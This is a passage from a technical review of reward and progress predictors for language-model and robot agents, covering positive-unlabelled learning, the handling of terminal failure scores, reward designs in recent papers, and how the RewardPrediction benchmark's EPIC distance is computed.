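| 1/36 (three-block problem) | 0.97 |
| 0.25 | 0.80 |
| 0.65 | 0.61 |
| 1 | 0.50 |

Successes among the negatives do little harm when the negatives come from random runs. Even in the three-block problem, where chance successes are common, they lower a successful run's score by only 0.03, which is too little to justify discarding 85% of the random runs. The harm is serious when the negatives come from a competent agent, and once the agent has mastered the task, a perfect run scores no higher than 0.5.

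Failures still score 0 in this calculation, so the order remains correct. A real network may do worse. Xu and Denil (2019), in *Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning*, argue that once the agent behaves like the expert, the network can tell their recordings apart only by irrelevant features. It may then give low scores to any run it has not memorised.

### Positive-unlabelled learning

Xu and Denil propose treating the agent's runs as unlabelled, with their success or failure unknown, instead of labelling them failures. Positive-unlabelled learning then trains a classifier from known positive examples and unlabelled ones. The method predates their paper, but they applied it to adversarial imitation and to learning rewards from annotated data.

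Let $\eta$ be the share of successes among the agent's runs, and $f(x)$ the predicted chance that run $x$ is a success. The loss is $\ell_1 = -\log f(x)$ for a success and $\ell_0 = -\log(1-f(x))$ for a failure. If someone had labelled every run, the expected loss, or risk, would be

$$R = \eta\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{success}}[\ell_1] + (1-\eta)\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{failure}}[\ell_0]$$

Nobody knows which runs are failures, so the second term looks impossible to compute. But the agent's runs are a mixture of successes and failures:

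$$p_{\text{agent}}(x) = \eta\,p_{\text{success}}(x) + (1-\eta)\,p_{\text{failure}}(x)$$

Averaging $\ell_0$ over both sides and rearranging gives

$$(1-\eta)\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{failure}}[\ell_0] = \mathbb{E}_{\text{agent}}[\ell_0] - \eta\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{success}}[\ell_0]$$

Expert runs can stand in for the successes. Substituting them produces a risk that needs no labelled failures:

$$R = \eta\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}[\ell_1] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{agent}}[\ell_0] - \eta\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}[\ell_0]$$

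The method first treats all the agent's runs as failures, then subtracts the loss wrongly added by the successes among them. For example, suppose 30% of the runs succeed, and a predictor scores successes 0.8 and failures 0.1. The loss is 1.609 for a success labelled as a failure and 0.105 for a real failure. Treating every run as a failure gives an average loss of 0.3 × 1.609 + 0.7 × 0.105, or 0.557. Subtracting 0.3 × 1.609 leaves 0.074, the contribution of the real failures.

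The derivation of positive-unlabelled learning assumes that the agent's successes look like the expert's. When the expert examples are a solver's direct runs, the losses measured on them do not cancel the penalty on an agent that had to search. Positive-unlabelled learning therefore can't correct the low score of a successful search unless the positive examples include some searching.

### The non-negative correction

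The subtraction lets a flexible network push the estimated loss on failures below zero by memorising the expert runs. Suppose it scores those runs 0.999 and everything from the agent 0.01. With $\eta$ = 0.3, the estimated loss becomes 0.010 − 0.3 × 6.91, or −2.06. A real average of these losses can't be negative, so the estimate is no longer useful, but training would keep lowering it.

Kiryo, Niu and colleagues (2017), in *Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Non-Negative Risk Estimator*, set a floor of zero:

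$$\tilde{R} = \eta\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}[\ell_1] + \max\big(0,\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{agent}}[\ell_0] - \eta\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}[\ell_0]\big)$$

In training, they compute this on small batches. When the difference falls below a chosen tolerance, their algorithm steps in the opposite direction, which brings the two groups' scores closer together.

They tested the correction on separating even from odd handwritten digits, with 100 labelled positives and 59,900 unlabelled images. Without the correction, the training risk fell below zero, and the test risk was higher than for an ordinary classifier trained on only 100 positives and 50 negatives. With it, the test risk was the lowest of the three. The correction makes the risk estimate slightly too high on average, but they prove that this bias shrinks exponentially as the amount of data grows.

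### Tests on simulated robots

Xu and Denil applied the corrected loss to adversarial imitation in three simulated tasks: walking on two legs, lifting a banana-shaped object with a robot arm, and stacking a red cube on a blue one. They used 50 expert trajectories for each of the first two tasks and 200 for stacking. The comparison method treated all the agent's experience as negative.

All versions came close to the expert at walking. The ordinary classifier failed at lifting unless its training images were heavily varied, for example by random cropping and brightness changes. Even then, it learned more slowly and ended with worse performance than the positive-unlabelled version, which came close to the expert. The positive-unlabelled version did much better than the others at stacking but did not reach the best possible performance.

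The most direct evidence comes from the lifting task, where Xu and Denil held some demonstrations back from training. The ordinary classifier kept recognising the demonstrations it had trained on as successes, but it classified more and more of the held-back ones as failures. The positive-unlabelled classifier recognised both groups as successes throughout, and it classified more of the agent's runs as successes as the agent improved.

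They also used the method to guard a reward model trained on annotated states. The annotated states are the positives, and the unlabelled pool is every state the agent has visited. The classifier estimates whether a state is familiar enough for the reward model to be reliable, and if not, the reward becomes zero. Without this guard, one agent earned high predicted rewards after dropping the object, because the gripper was out of the camera's view. With it, the reward fell as soon as the gripper left the camera's view. A progress predictor could use the same guard against situations missing from its training data.

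Żołna, Novikov and colleagues (2020) applied the idea to fixed recordings in *Offline Learning from Demonstrations and Unlabeled Experience*. Their method, ORIL, learns a reward from demonstrations and unlabelled runs, uses it to label all the data, and trains a robot without any further attempts. They tested it on four simulated block tasks with 8,000 recorded episodes each. Each successful episode had a 1 in 16 chance of becoming a demonstration, and all the other episodes, including the remaining successes, stayed in the unlabelled pool.

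The table gives average returns for two of the tasks. An episode lasts 400 steps and earns a reward of 1 for each step at which the task is solved.

| Reward used to train the robot | Slide | Stack banana |
|---|---|---|
| 1 for demonstrations, 0 for everything else | 58 | 208 |
| Learned, with unlabelled runs as negatives | 173 | 232 |
| Learned, positive-unlabelled | 214 | 257 |
| True reward | 312 | 300 |

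Giving every unlabelled run a fixed reward of zero did worst. Training a reward model helped even when those runs were treated as negatives, because a regularised model can still score a success highly when it is labelled 0. The positive-unlabelled loss added 41 points in one task and 25 in another, and removing it lowered the return in three of four tasks.

These conditions were favourable because the demonstrations were a random sample of the successful episodes and therefore resembled the successes hidden among the negatives almost perfectly. A solver's demonstrations would not resemble a language-model agent's successes as closely.

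### Guessing the share wrongly

The derivation treats $\eta$ as known, but in practice someone has to guess it. The effect of a wrong guess follows from the same loss. Let $q$ be the true share of successes among the agent's runs and $h$ the guess. If a network can perfectly separate successes from failures, a successful run contributes to the risk in proportion to

$$-h\log f - (q-h)\log(1-f)$$

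When the guess is too low, the minimum is at $f = h/q$. With a true share of 0.8 and a guess of 0.2, a success scores 0.25, so it would be rejected at a threshold of 0.5. The ordinary classifier would give the same run 0.56.

A guess that is too high causes the opposite problem. Suppose the true share is 0.25 and the guess is 0.5. If the network scores successes 0.99, the corrected term stays at or below zero until failures score above 0.78, so nothing in the loss pushes their scores lower than that.

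Xu and Denil found this pattern in the lifting task. The classifier predicted failure for everything when the guess was low and success for everything when it was high. A guess of 0.5 classified both kinds of run correctly and produced the best-performing robot. They chose 0.5 by trying several values and warn that the best value depends on the task and the number of demonstrations.

A fixed guess also becomes outdated as the agent learns. With a guess of 0.5, a success scores as follows:

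| True share of successes | Ordinary classifier | Positive-unlabelled, guess of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.77 |
| 0.80 | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The advantage is gone by the time every run succeeds. In practice it fades more slowly, because the pool also contains the agent's early failures. Xu and Denil acknowledge that the share should rise during training, but they leave varying it to future work.

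Żołna and colleagues also fixed the assumed share of successes at 0.5, although they say that only about 25% of their robot episodes succeeded. Their demonstration counts suggest that the rate varied more, since 161 to 298 demonstrations per task, with a 1 in 16 chance of selection, imply success rates between 32% and 60%. The assumed share was probably too high for most of the tasks, but the method still helped. The loss printed in the paper omits the non-negative correction, so training never stops pushing the scores of failures down.

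*A Simple Solution for Offline Imitation from Observations and Examples* (Yan, Schwing and Wang, 2023) describes a later method that depends less on the guessed share. They train a first classifier with the corrected loss and a share of 0.2, and use it only to rank the unlabelled trajectories. They then take the lowest 80% as "safe" negatives and train a second classifier on those. They report that the results are not sensitive to the share, which is plausible because a wrong guess changes the scores more than their order. But 0.2 was also close to the true share in their main datasets, where expert behaviour made up a sixth of the unlabelled steps.

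A predictor could still learn from random runs that fail the success check, alongside an agent's unlabelled attempts. *Classification from Positive, Unlabeled and Biased Negative Data* (Hsieh, Niu and Sugiyama, 2018) combines positives and unlabelled examples with negatives that represent only a small part of all possible negatives. The failed random runs fit this description because they are definite failures of one narrow kind.

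The positives may need the same caution. *Unlabeled Imperfect Demonstrations in Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2023) treats the demonstrations as the unlabelled mixture. This approach would suit demonstrations from a language-model expert like the one Lan and colleagues studied in WebShop, which failed in nearly two thirds of its runs.

If people can judge some of the attempts, they can estimate the share of successes instead of guessing it. If they check 100 randomly chosen attempts and find 30 successes, the true share is probably between 21% and 39%, so 50% is unlikely. They would have to repeat the check as the agent improves, but each round also produces 100 trajectories with reliable labels.

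## Clipping and normalising terminal failure scores

Some environments give failed attempts a specific score rather than just withholding reward. In ScienceWorld, an agent can collect up to 100 points, and an attempt that fails outright ends with −100. Shen and colleagues clip this score to 0 to keep the rewards bounded, which can change what an agent should do.

### How ScienceWorld scores an attempt

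*ScienceWorld* (Wang, Jansen and colleagues, 2022) has 30 kinds of task based on the elementary-school science curriculum. In one, the agent must test whether a metal fork conducts electricity. It focuses on the fork, wires it into a circuit with a light bulb, and puts it in a blue box if the bulb lights or a green box if it doesn't.

The score rises as the agent meets subgoals. Each task has required subgoals and between 2 and 15 optional ones, such as turning on the stove or warming a substance by 10°C. The optional subgoals steer agents towards the standard solution, so an agent that boils water over a campfire may earn fewer points along the way than one that uses the stove.

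An attempt ends when the agent succeeds, when it fails, or after 100 steps. The most likely triggers for outright failure are actions that commit the agent to an answer. The agent uses "focus on" to declare which object it intends to work with, so focusing on the wrong object is a wrong answer. Putting the fork in the wrong box is also a wrong answer, but opening the wrong cupboard only wastes a step.

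The averages in the *ScienceWorld* paper seem to exclude the negative score. A random agent with 100 steps should often focus on the wrong object, but its average score is at least 0 on every task.

In RewardPrediction, clipping can change very few labels. The expert's steps have interpolated labels, and every step of a random run is labelled 0 whatever the environment returned, so clipping can affect only the padded steps. Clipping matters far more in a dataset that keeps the native rewards of failed attempts, such as one built from an agent's own runs.

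### What −100 does to training and testing

Suppose an attempt scores 0, 10, 40 and 70, and then fails with −100. A predictor is off by 10 points on each of the first four steps and misses the failure, predicting 70 at the end. Its squared errors total 400 on the first four steps and 28,900 on the last, so the last step accounts for almost 99% of the loss. Clipping the −100 to 0 reduces the last squared error to 4,900, which is about a sixth of the original but still most of the loss.

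Cross-entropy fails completely. Dividing the scores by 100 turns the last target into −1, and the loss becomes

$$L = \log r - 2\log(1-r)$$

If a terminal failure score is negative and used directly as the target, the cross-entropy loss falls without limit as the prediction $r$ approaches 0. Training would keep pushing the prediction down and never reach a minimum. Cross-entropy needs targets between 0 and 1, so the dataset builder has to clip or rescale the scores to fit that range.

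The ranking loss has neither problem, because it uses only the order of two scores. Shen and colleagues train their predictors with this loss, so they didn't need clipping for training. Clipping may even remove some usable pairs, because the ranking loss can't learn from a tie. A failure scored −100 ranks below an agent that has done nothing, which scores 0, but a failure clipped to 0 ties with it.

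Boundedness matters more for the benchmark's test. EPIC distance depends on correlation, and a single extreme value can dominate a correlation. Compare two flawed predictors on the same five steps. One predicts 50 until the attempt fails and then 0, so it detects the failure but sees no progress. The other gets the first four scores exactly right and misses the failure. Their EPIC distances depend heavily on the target for the last step:

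| Target for the last step | Detects only the failure | Detects only the progress |
|---|---|---|
| −100 | 0.22 | 0.75 |
| 0 (clipped) | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| 70 (last score kept) | 0.88 | 0.00 |

With the raw score, the test mostly measures whether a predictor detects the failure. With clipped scores, the two predictors perform almost equally. Rescaling the raw scores to run from 0 to 1 would not change the result, because linear rescaling does not affect correlation.

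### Five treatments of one failed attempt

| Treatment | Labels for the five steps | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Raw | 0, 10, 40, 70, −100 | Nothing, but the last value dominates |
| Clipped, then divided by 100 | 0, 0.10, 0.40, 0.70, 0 | The difference between failing and having done nothing |
| Linearly rescaled | 0.50, 0.55, 0.70, 0.85, 0 | Zero as the label for "nothing done" |
| Last score kept | 0, 0.10, 0.40, 0.70, 0.70 | The failure |
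| Last score kept, with a failure flag | The same, plus flags 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 | The convenience of a single number |

Clipping does less damage within a long record than at a single step, because a drop from 0.70 to 0 still reveals the failure if the score otherwise never falls. But an agent whose first action is fatal gets the same zeros as an agent that does nothing, and whether the two should be labelled the same depends on what the predictor is for. If an agent's reward is the change in its progress label, a fatal mistake gives an agent at 0.70 a reward of -0.70, while an agent with no points gets no penalty for the same mistake.

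Linear rescaling adds 100 to each score and divides by 200. This keeps the scores in the same order but puts all real progress in the upper half of the range. That is a problem for a predictor trained on several environments, because 0.5 would mean no progress in ScienceWorld but halfway to completion in ALFWorld.

Keeping the last score is reasonable if the label should record only how much work the agent completed. If the label is used as a reward, however, the agent receives no penalty for a fatal mistake. A failure flag avoids this, but whoever uses the predictor then has to decide how heavily to penalise failure.

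### Stop or gamble

An agent holding 40 points can stop, or it can try an action that brings the score to 100 with probability $p$ and otherwise fails the task. On raw scores, it should act if

$$100p - 100(1-p) > 40, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p > 0.7$$

After clipping, a failure brings 0 instead of −100. The condition becomes $100p > 40$, so the agent should act whenever $p$ exceeds 0.4. Linear rescaling keeps the threshold at 0.7, since stopping is worth 0.70, success 1 and failure 0. The threshold also depends on how many points the agent holds:

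| Points held | Threshold, raw or rescaled | Threshold, clipped |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 40 | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| 70 | 0.85 | 0.70 |

Clipping can make a random guess score higher than stopping. In another version of the fork task, the simulator generates an unknown substance, and the agent can learn whether it conducts only by testing it. Suppose an agent with 40 points skips the test and picks one of the two boxes at random. The right box brings the score to 100, and the wrong one counts as outright failure. Stopping is worth 0.4 after clipping and 0.7 after normalising, while the guess averages 0.5 under both. The guess is therefore better than stopping on clipped scores, but worse on raw or normalised ones. Testing the substance first is better than either if the agent can manage it, but a weak agent often can't, and clipped scores would teach it to guess.

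The raw threshold is not automatically the right one, because the designers of the environment chose −100 and could have chosen another number. With a separate failure flag, the cost becomes an explicit choice. If failing costs $c$ points in addition to leaving the agent at 40, it should act when

$$p > \frac{c}{60 + c}$$

A failure penalty of 140 gives the raw threshold of 0.7, and a penalty of 40 gives the clipped threshold of 0.4. If there is no penalty for failure, the agent should try anything with a chance of success.

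Shen and colleagues do not report testing these alternatives. In their ablations, they vary StateFactory's state representation, goal interpretation, embeddings and language model, but not the clipping.

### Ratings of plus and minus one

A simpler way to keep rewards bounded is to define them that way from the start. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *RLAnything*, give every attempt an outcome $O$ of +1 or −1. A language model also rates each step three times as +1 or −1, and the step's reward is the outcome plus the average rating:

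$$R = O + \frac{1}{3}\sum_{j=1}^{3} S_j$$

A rating of −1 can mean either that the step made no progress or that it was an error. In the attempt whose steps scored 0, 10, 40, 70 and −100, the first step achieved nothing and the last was fatal. If the ratings are consistent, the five rewards are −2, 0, 0, 0 and −2, so the wasted step receives the same penalty as the fatal one.

*RLAnything* then standardises the rewards at each step number across several attempts at the same task. This removes the overall scale, so outcomes of 1 and 0 would work much like +1 and −1, but the outcome would count half as much relative to the ratings.

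Standardising would not make a raw −100 harmless. Take four attempts with final scores of 10, 40, 70 and −100:

| Final score | Standardised, raw | Standardised after clipping |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.08 | −0.73 |
| 40 | 0.54 | 0.37 |
| 70 | 1.01 | 1.46 |
| −100 | −1.63 | −1.10 |

With raw scores, the failure lowers the average so much that the agent learns to repeat the 10-point attempt. Clipping the failure's score keeps the average high enough that the agent learns to avoid that attempt instead.

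In the ALFWorld experiments, success on familiar kinds of task rose from 39.0% to 51.1% with a fixed reward model, to 55.6% when the reward model also learned, and to 60.2% when the system also adjusted task difficulty. This ablation does not test the choice of +1 and −1.

The *BlueLM-GUI Technical Report* uses a three-level rating that separates useless steps from harmful ones, which *RLAnything* groups together. A necessary step gets +1, a harmless but useless step gets 0, and a step that takes the task off course gets −1. The same five steps would be rated 0, +1, +1, +1 and −1. The phone agent's training standardises these ratings within each attempt, so the wasted step gets −0.50 and the fatal one gets −1.75. With only two levels, both would get −1.22.

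Standardising within an attempt has its own drawback, because a step's score then depends on the steps around it. One useless step among four harmful ones gets +2.00, although the score for the whole attempt partly offsets this.

None of the report's ablations compares three levels with two. The only one that concerns rewards replaces a single overall judgement with a list of conditions that must all hold, each checked against a particular screen, and repeats the judging five times. Success rose from 72.52% to 77.42% with the same reward formula, so judging errors can lower success by several points even when the scale is well designed.

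### Counting the steps that remain

Robots often finish a task eventually but slowly, and an outcome of +1 hides the delay. Physical Intelligence (2025), in *π∗0.6*, trained a robot policy with the help of a value function based on time. The reward at each step is

$$r_t = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{at the last step, if the attempt succeeded} \\ -C_{\text{fail}} & \text{at the last step, if it failed} \\ -1 & \text{at every other step} \end{cases}$$

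In a successful attempt, the remaining rewards sum to minus the number of steps left. The large constant $C_{\text{fail}}$ ensures that failed attempts have low values. The method then scales the values to lie between −1 and 0, using the maximum length of an attempt at each task. Forty remaining steps give −0.40 in a task that lasts up to 100 steps and −0.08 in one that lasts up to 500. According to the paper, the method scales each task separately because typical lengths differ widely between tasks.

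The failure penalty needs some care at the lower limit. If $C_{\text{fail}}$ is at least the maximum length and values stop at −1, every step of a failed attempt gets the same target of −1, including the good steps. That resembles the flat zero label for random runs. The difference is that π∗0.6 learns from successes and failures by the same robot, which often look alike at first. For a state from which 80% of attempts succeed with 40 of 100 steps to go, the average target is

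$$0.8 \times (-0.40) + 0.2 \times (-1) = -0.52$$

The value therefore starts fairly high and falls once the attempt begins to look like a failure. In one unsuccessful run shown in the paper, the value drops when the robot makes mistakes.

The same −0.52 would describe a state from which the robot always succeeds in 52 steps, so the average can't distinguish a risky state from a slow one. The value function's full output can, because it gives a probability for each of 201 possible values. In the risky state, it would put 80% near −0.40 and 20% near −1. π∗0.6 uses only the average, which loses this distinction, but a progress predictor could report both values with their probabilities.

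### Separate outputs for progress and failure

In *FIERCE*, Tan, Tu and colleagues (2026) train a model with separate outputs for the progress so far and for the risk that the attempt will fail, given the action the robot is about to take. They stress that risk is not 1 minus progress. For example, a robot that pushes a misaligned connector towards its socket appears to be advancing, but it may jam the connector. If it pulls back to realign, its progress falls but its chance of success improves.

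The reward combines four things: the verified outcome, a small cost for time, the predicted risk $\hat f$, and the change in predicted progress $\hat p$. Leaving out the cost for time and discounting, the reward for a step before the end is

$$r = \alpha(\hat p_{\text{after}} - \hat p_{\text{before}}) - \beta \hat f$$

Suppose pushing raises progress from 0.60 to 0.65 at a risk of 0.5, while pulling back lowers it to 0.50 at a risk of 0.1. With $\alpha = 1$, pulling back earns more than pushing only when $\beta$ exceeds 0.375. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that a very large $\beta$ could make the robot too cautious.

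At the end of an attempt, the progress term returns to zero and the robot receives a fixed bonus for success or a fixed penalty for failure. Progress therefore guides the robot during the attempt, but failing at 90% progress is no better than failing at 10%.

The risk output learns from final outcomes. Every step of a failed run is labelled 1 and every step of a successful run is labelled 0, so the labels don't show when a run went wrong. On unfamiliar simulated tasks, the model gave a failed run a higher risk score than a successful one 82% of the time after seeing whole runs, but only 69% after seeing the first half, compared with 50% for guessing.

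*FIERCE* includes an ablation of the failure penalty. Tan and colleagues trained a real robot on two tasks with 300 attempts each, once with the penalty and once without it ($\beta = 0$). They trained the risk output in both cases.

| Training signal | Peg in hole | Stacking cups |
|---|---|---|
| With failure penalty | 91% | 93% |
| Without failure penalty | 82% | 88% |
| Robometer's rewards | 80% | 86% |

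With the penalty, the robot also reached 80% success sooner, after 180 attempts instead of 270 on the first task and 150 instead of 210 on the second. But the evidence is thin, because each condition had a single training run, and a gap of 9 points could be partly luck even with 100 test trials per condition. The ablation doesn't show that two outputs work better than one, since both versions had two outputs.

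For robots, the timing of a penalty can matter as much as its size. In ScienceWorld the fatal action ends the attempt, but a robot may knock a part out of reach and keep moving for another minute. *When to Stop Penalizing Actions?* (2026) uses a vision-language model to find the interval in which an attempt went wrong. Training raised the average overlap with annotated intervals from 28.5% to 72.1% on 220 failures from seven tasks. A failure flag could be limited to such an interval instead of applying to every step.

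### When the time runs out

An attempt can also end because it reaches a limit. Suppose an agent in ScienceWorld has 70 points when it reaches the 100-step limit. It has made no fatal mistake and might have finished in two more steps, so the attempt should not be treated as an outright failure. Its progress label should stay at 0.70, and its failure flag should be set to unknown.

Experimenters choose step limits for convenience and sometimes change them. *RLAnything* allows 40 steps per attempt in ALFWorld during training and 60 in evaluation. An agent that needs 50 steps would therefore succeed in evaluation but fail in training, where the attempt is presumably labelled −1 because every outcome must be +1 or −1.

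A deadline can also be part of the task, as when a robot has to place a part before the conveyor moves on. Missing such a deadline is a real failure. Tan and colleagues end an attempt when the robot succeeds, fails in a predefined way or misses a declared deadline. If an operator or an external limit stops the robot, they don't assume that it failed, and they don't train the risk output on attempts with unknown outcomes. The risk output also takes the time remaining as an input. Without it, identical records would have different labels whenever one agent had time to finish and another did not.

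Value functions need a further adjustment when an external limit ends an episode. Suppose each step has a reward of −1, and the limit stops a robot that is 20 steps from finishing. Recording the remaining return as 0 would treat the interruption as a success, while applying the penalty $C_{\text{fail}}$ would treat it as a failure. The usual solution is to use the value function's estimate for the last state, here about −20. If no reliable estimate exists, Tan and colleagues exclude the step.

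Attempts can also end because the environment breaks. When an expired login, a redesigned app or a network error stops a phone agent, the evaluators in *BlueLM-GUI Technical Report* discard the attempt, reset the phone and run the task again. Anyone collecting negative examples could do the same if they record why each attempt ended.

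## How the trained predictors perform in tests

EPIC distance, the error measure of the RewardPrediction benchmark, takes its name from Equivalent Policy-Invariant Comparison, a method for comparing reward functions. The benchmark computes it from the correlation $\rho$ between the predictions and the progress labels:

$$D_{\text{EPIC}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

Predictions that rise and fall exactly in line with the labels have a correlation of 1 and a distance of 0. Unrelated predictions have a distance of 0.71, and exactly opposite ones have a distance of 1. Correlation ignores scale, so a predictor whose output climbs evenly from 0.40 to 0.50 over a demonstration also gets a distance of 0. A low distance therefore doesn't show that a score of 0.9 means "nearly finished".

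### How the benchmark scores a random run

Shen and colleagues report the average distance over all trajectories, but half of those are random runs, whose labels are flat, so the correlation is undefined for them. The paper doesn't say how the benchmark handles these runs.

The published results show that the benchmark neither skips the random runs nor treats every undefined correlation as zero. If it skipped the random runs, a baseline that only counts steps would score close to 0, because its output almost matches the labels of a demonstration, but that baseline scores 0.540. If it treated every undefined correlation as zero, each random run would get 0.71 and no average could fall below 0.35, but the lowest reported average is 0.115.

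A likelier answer is that the benchmark joins the two runs of a pair and computes one correlation for both. Suppose the runs are long and equally so. The step counter's output $u$ rises evenly from 0 to 1 in each run, while the labels are $u$ in the demonstration and 0 in the random run. The variance is then 1/12 for the predictions and 5/48 for the labels, and the covariance is 1/24, so

$$\rho = \frac{1/24}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{12}\cdot\tfrac{5}{48}}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt5} \approx 0.447$$

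This gives a distance of 0.526. The same calculation gives 0.547 for a pair with six steps in each run, and the reported 0.540 lies between the two. This suggests pooling, but pooling is inferred only from this arithmetic, and padding and unequal lengths would also shift the result.

Pooling would make the benchmark generous to a predictor that recognises experts and knows nothing else:

| Output for a long pair | Correlation | EPIC distance |
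|---|---|---|
| Step count in both runs | 0.45 | 0.53 |
| 1 throughout the demonstration, 0 throughout the random run | 0.77 | 0.34 |
| The correct labels | 1.00 | 0.00 |

The predictor in the middle row gives no information about how far the expert has got, yet its distance of 0.34 would be a fairly good result on this benchmark.

### Within and across environments

The table gives each predictor's EPIC distance in each environment. Shen and colleagues trained the predictors in the first six rows. Those in the last three were not trained on the benchmark's data.

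| Predictor | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld | WebShop | BlocksWorld | TextWorld | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on ALFWorld | 0.212 | 0.542 | 0.618 | 0.596 | 0.414 | 0.476 |
| Trained on ScienceWorld | 0.506 | 0.305 | 0.661 | 0.706 | 0.580 | 0.552 |
| Trained on WebShop | 0.707 | 0.624 | 0.242 | 0.706 | 0.707 | 0.597 |
| Trained on BlocksWorld | 0.556 | 0.471 | 0.596 | 0.472 | 0.556 | 0.530 |
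| Trained on TextWorld | 0.523 | 0.658 | 0.678 | 0.604 | 0.203 | 0.533 |
| Trained on all five | 0.178 | 0.283 | 0.285 | 0.489 | 0.177 | 0.282 |
| Step counter | 0.532 | 0.508 | 0.535 | 0.589 | 0.536 | 0.540 |
| Language model as judge | 0.366 | 0.391 | 0.374 | 0.363 | 0.115 | 0.322 |
| StateFactory | 0.285 | 0.288 | 0.286 | 0.427 | 0.201 | 0.297 |

The specialised predictors average 0.287 in their own environment. In the other four, they average 0.600, worse than counting steps. Only four of the twenty transfers beat the step counter, and the best is from ALFWorld to TextWorld, two text games with similar commands. The WebShop predictor scores 0.71, the value for no correlation, in three of the four unfamiliar environments.

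On average, error more than doubles on unseen environments. Shen and colleagues put the rise at 138%, but the figures in the table give between 109% and 132%, depending on how one averages them, so the paper may have used another method.

BlocksWorld is the exception among the within-environment tests. Even the predictor trained there scores only 0.472, not far below the step counter. The labels may partly explain this, since random runs in BlocksWorld often include useful moves that are labelled 0.

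The predictor trained on all five environments has the lowest average, 0.282, and beats the specialists in three of the five. However, it was trained on every environment in the test. The paper reports no experiment that trains on four environments and tests on the fifth, which would show whether variety helps with a new one.

### StateFactory

StateFactory comes close to that result, scoring 0.297 without training on any trajectories. After each step, a language model updates a list of the objects that matter, each with attributes such as location and temperature. It writes the goal in the same form, for example a potato that is hot and on the dining table. A smaller model then measures how similar the two descriptions are. For each object in the goal, StateFactory finds the best match in the current state. The score for a match is the similarity of the two objects multiplied by the average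 similarity of their attributes. If the agent is holding the hot potato, the object might match at 1, the temperature at 1 and the location at 0.4, for a score of 0.70. If the agent had heated a tomato instead, and a tomato's similarity to a potato were 0.6, the score would be 0.42. When a goal names several objects, StateFactory averages their scores.

The separate attributes seem to matter. Comparing raw observations with the goal gives a distance of 0.57. Filtered sentences reduce it to 0.43, sentences grouped by object to 0.35, and separate attributes to 0.30.

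However, the method needs a capable language model. The alternative is to give the same model the whole history and ask it directly for a score:

| Language model | Asked directly | Inside StateFactory |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 0.42, or 0.35 with reasoning | 0.58 |
| gpt-oss-20b, low reasoning effort | 0.32 | 0.36 |
| gpt-oss-20b, medium reasoning effort | 0.32 | 0.30 |

StateFactory performs best only in the last row, the configuration Shen and colleagues use for their main result. With Qwen3-14B, it does worse than the step counter.

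StateFactory also helps agents plan. Giving an agent its scores raised the agent's success rate from 34% to 56% in ALFWorld, from 85% to 93% in BlocksWorld, and from 22.6% to 35.0% in ScienceWorld. The trained predictors weren't tested this way, so the experiment can't show whether a lower EPIC distance leads to better plans. The gain in BlocksWorld suggests that the two are only weakly related, because StateFactory's distance there is a mediocre 0.427.

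### Does overfitting explain the failures?

Shen and colleagues conclude that trained predictors "overfit domain-specific surface patterns" and don't learn a general notion of progress. That may well be right, but the data show only that the error rises in a new environment, and several other features of the experiment could contribute to that rise.

Every trained predictor saw only random runs as negative examples. A predictor can tell experts from random policies by learning what aimless behaviour looks like in one environment, and that knowledge may be useless in another. Because no other type of negative was tried, the results can't show whether this or a general weakness of training explains any failure in new environments.

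Model size may also explain the difference in performance. The trained predictors have 1.5 billion parameters, and training adjusted only small add-on matrices, whereas StateFactory uses a model with 20 billion parameters. A fair test would train the larger model on the same pairs.

Xia and colleagues' predictor provides some evidence that training can transfer. It improved the average result over nine kinds of task, six of which it wasn't trained on. But it was also larger, and the average includes the three it was trained on, so the evidence is not conclusive. A direct experiment would keep the model and the demonstrations fixed and change only the negatives, from random runs to near misses or an agent's own failures.

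### Robot predictors and human judgement

Rule-based labels can hide errors that people would notice. In *Position* (ICML 2026), Tian, Wu and Bajcsy compared three robot reward models with human rankings. They argue that such models need far more recordings of bad behaviour.

The recordings came from RoboArena, a project in which evaluators at several sites run robot policies and give each attempt a score from 0 to 100. Tian and colleagues used 723 tasks with two to six attempts each. For every pair of attempts with different human scores, they checked whether a model ranked the two in the same order. They tested these models:

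- **ReWiND**, which learns from demonstrations and rewound videos. They trained it on a large public collection of robot demonstrations.
- **GVL**, which shows a general vision-language model the frames in random order and asks for a score for each. They used GPT-5.
- **Dopamine**, a vision-language model fine-tuned on constructed progress labels. It also sees an image of the goal.

On pick-and-place tasks, the models agreed with people on 72% to 77% of pairs. Agreement fell to the low to mid 60s for reorienting objects and pouring, and to between 52% and 62% for tool use, where guessing would give 50%. The tool-use figures are less certain because they come from only 47 tasks, compared with 427 for pick-and-place.

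In one example, the robot has to lift a lid with two hands and put it on the table without touching a bowl. It knocks the lid into the bowl, but all three models still give the attempt high scores. In another, the robot spills some of the nuts it is pouring onto a plate, but the scores from GVL and ReWiND keep rising. The usual test for robot reward models measures whether scores rise with time in expert videos, so it would miss both errors, and a model that only counted steps would pass it perfectly.

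Tian and colleagues rank each attempt by the sum of its step scores, which may lower the models' results. If attempts differ in length, a model that predicts progress will tend to give a slow attempt a higher total than a fast one, even when its estimate at every step is right.

### What examples of failure add

Tian and colleagues tested whether bad examples help by putting them in GVL's prompt, which requires no training. The first of three versions described typical failures in words, using the evaluators' comments. The second added images from real failed attempts, and the third also gave a score for each moment of a failure.

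Nobody had such scores, so they had GVL produce ten sets of scores for a pair of attempts and kept one that ranked the pair as the human did. They used the worse attempt and its scores as the example.

Descriptions alone made little difference. Adding images improved accuracy by about 8% on simple tasks, where failures are easy to see, such as grasping the wrong object. On harder tasks, images weren't enough, but adding step-by-step scores improved accuracy by about 10% in tool use and pouring. When a robot dropped a wiper halfway through a task, GVL lowered its score at the right moment only in the version with step-by-step scores.

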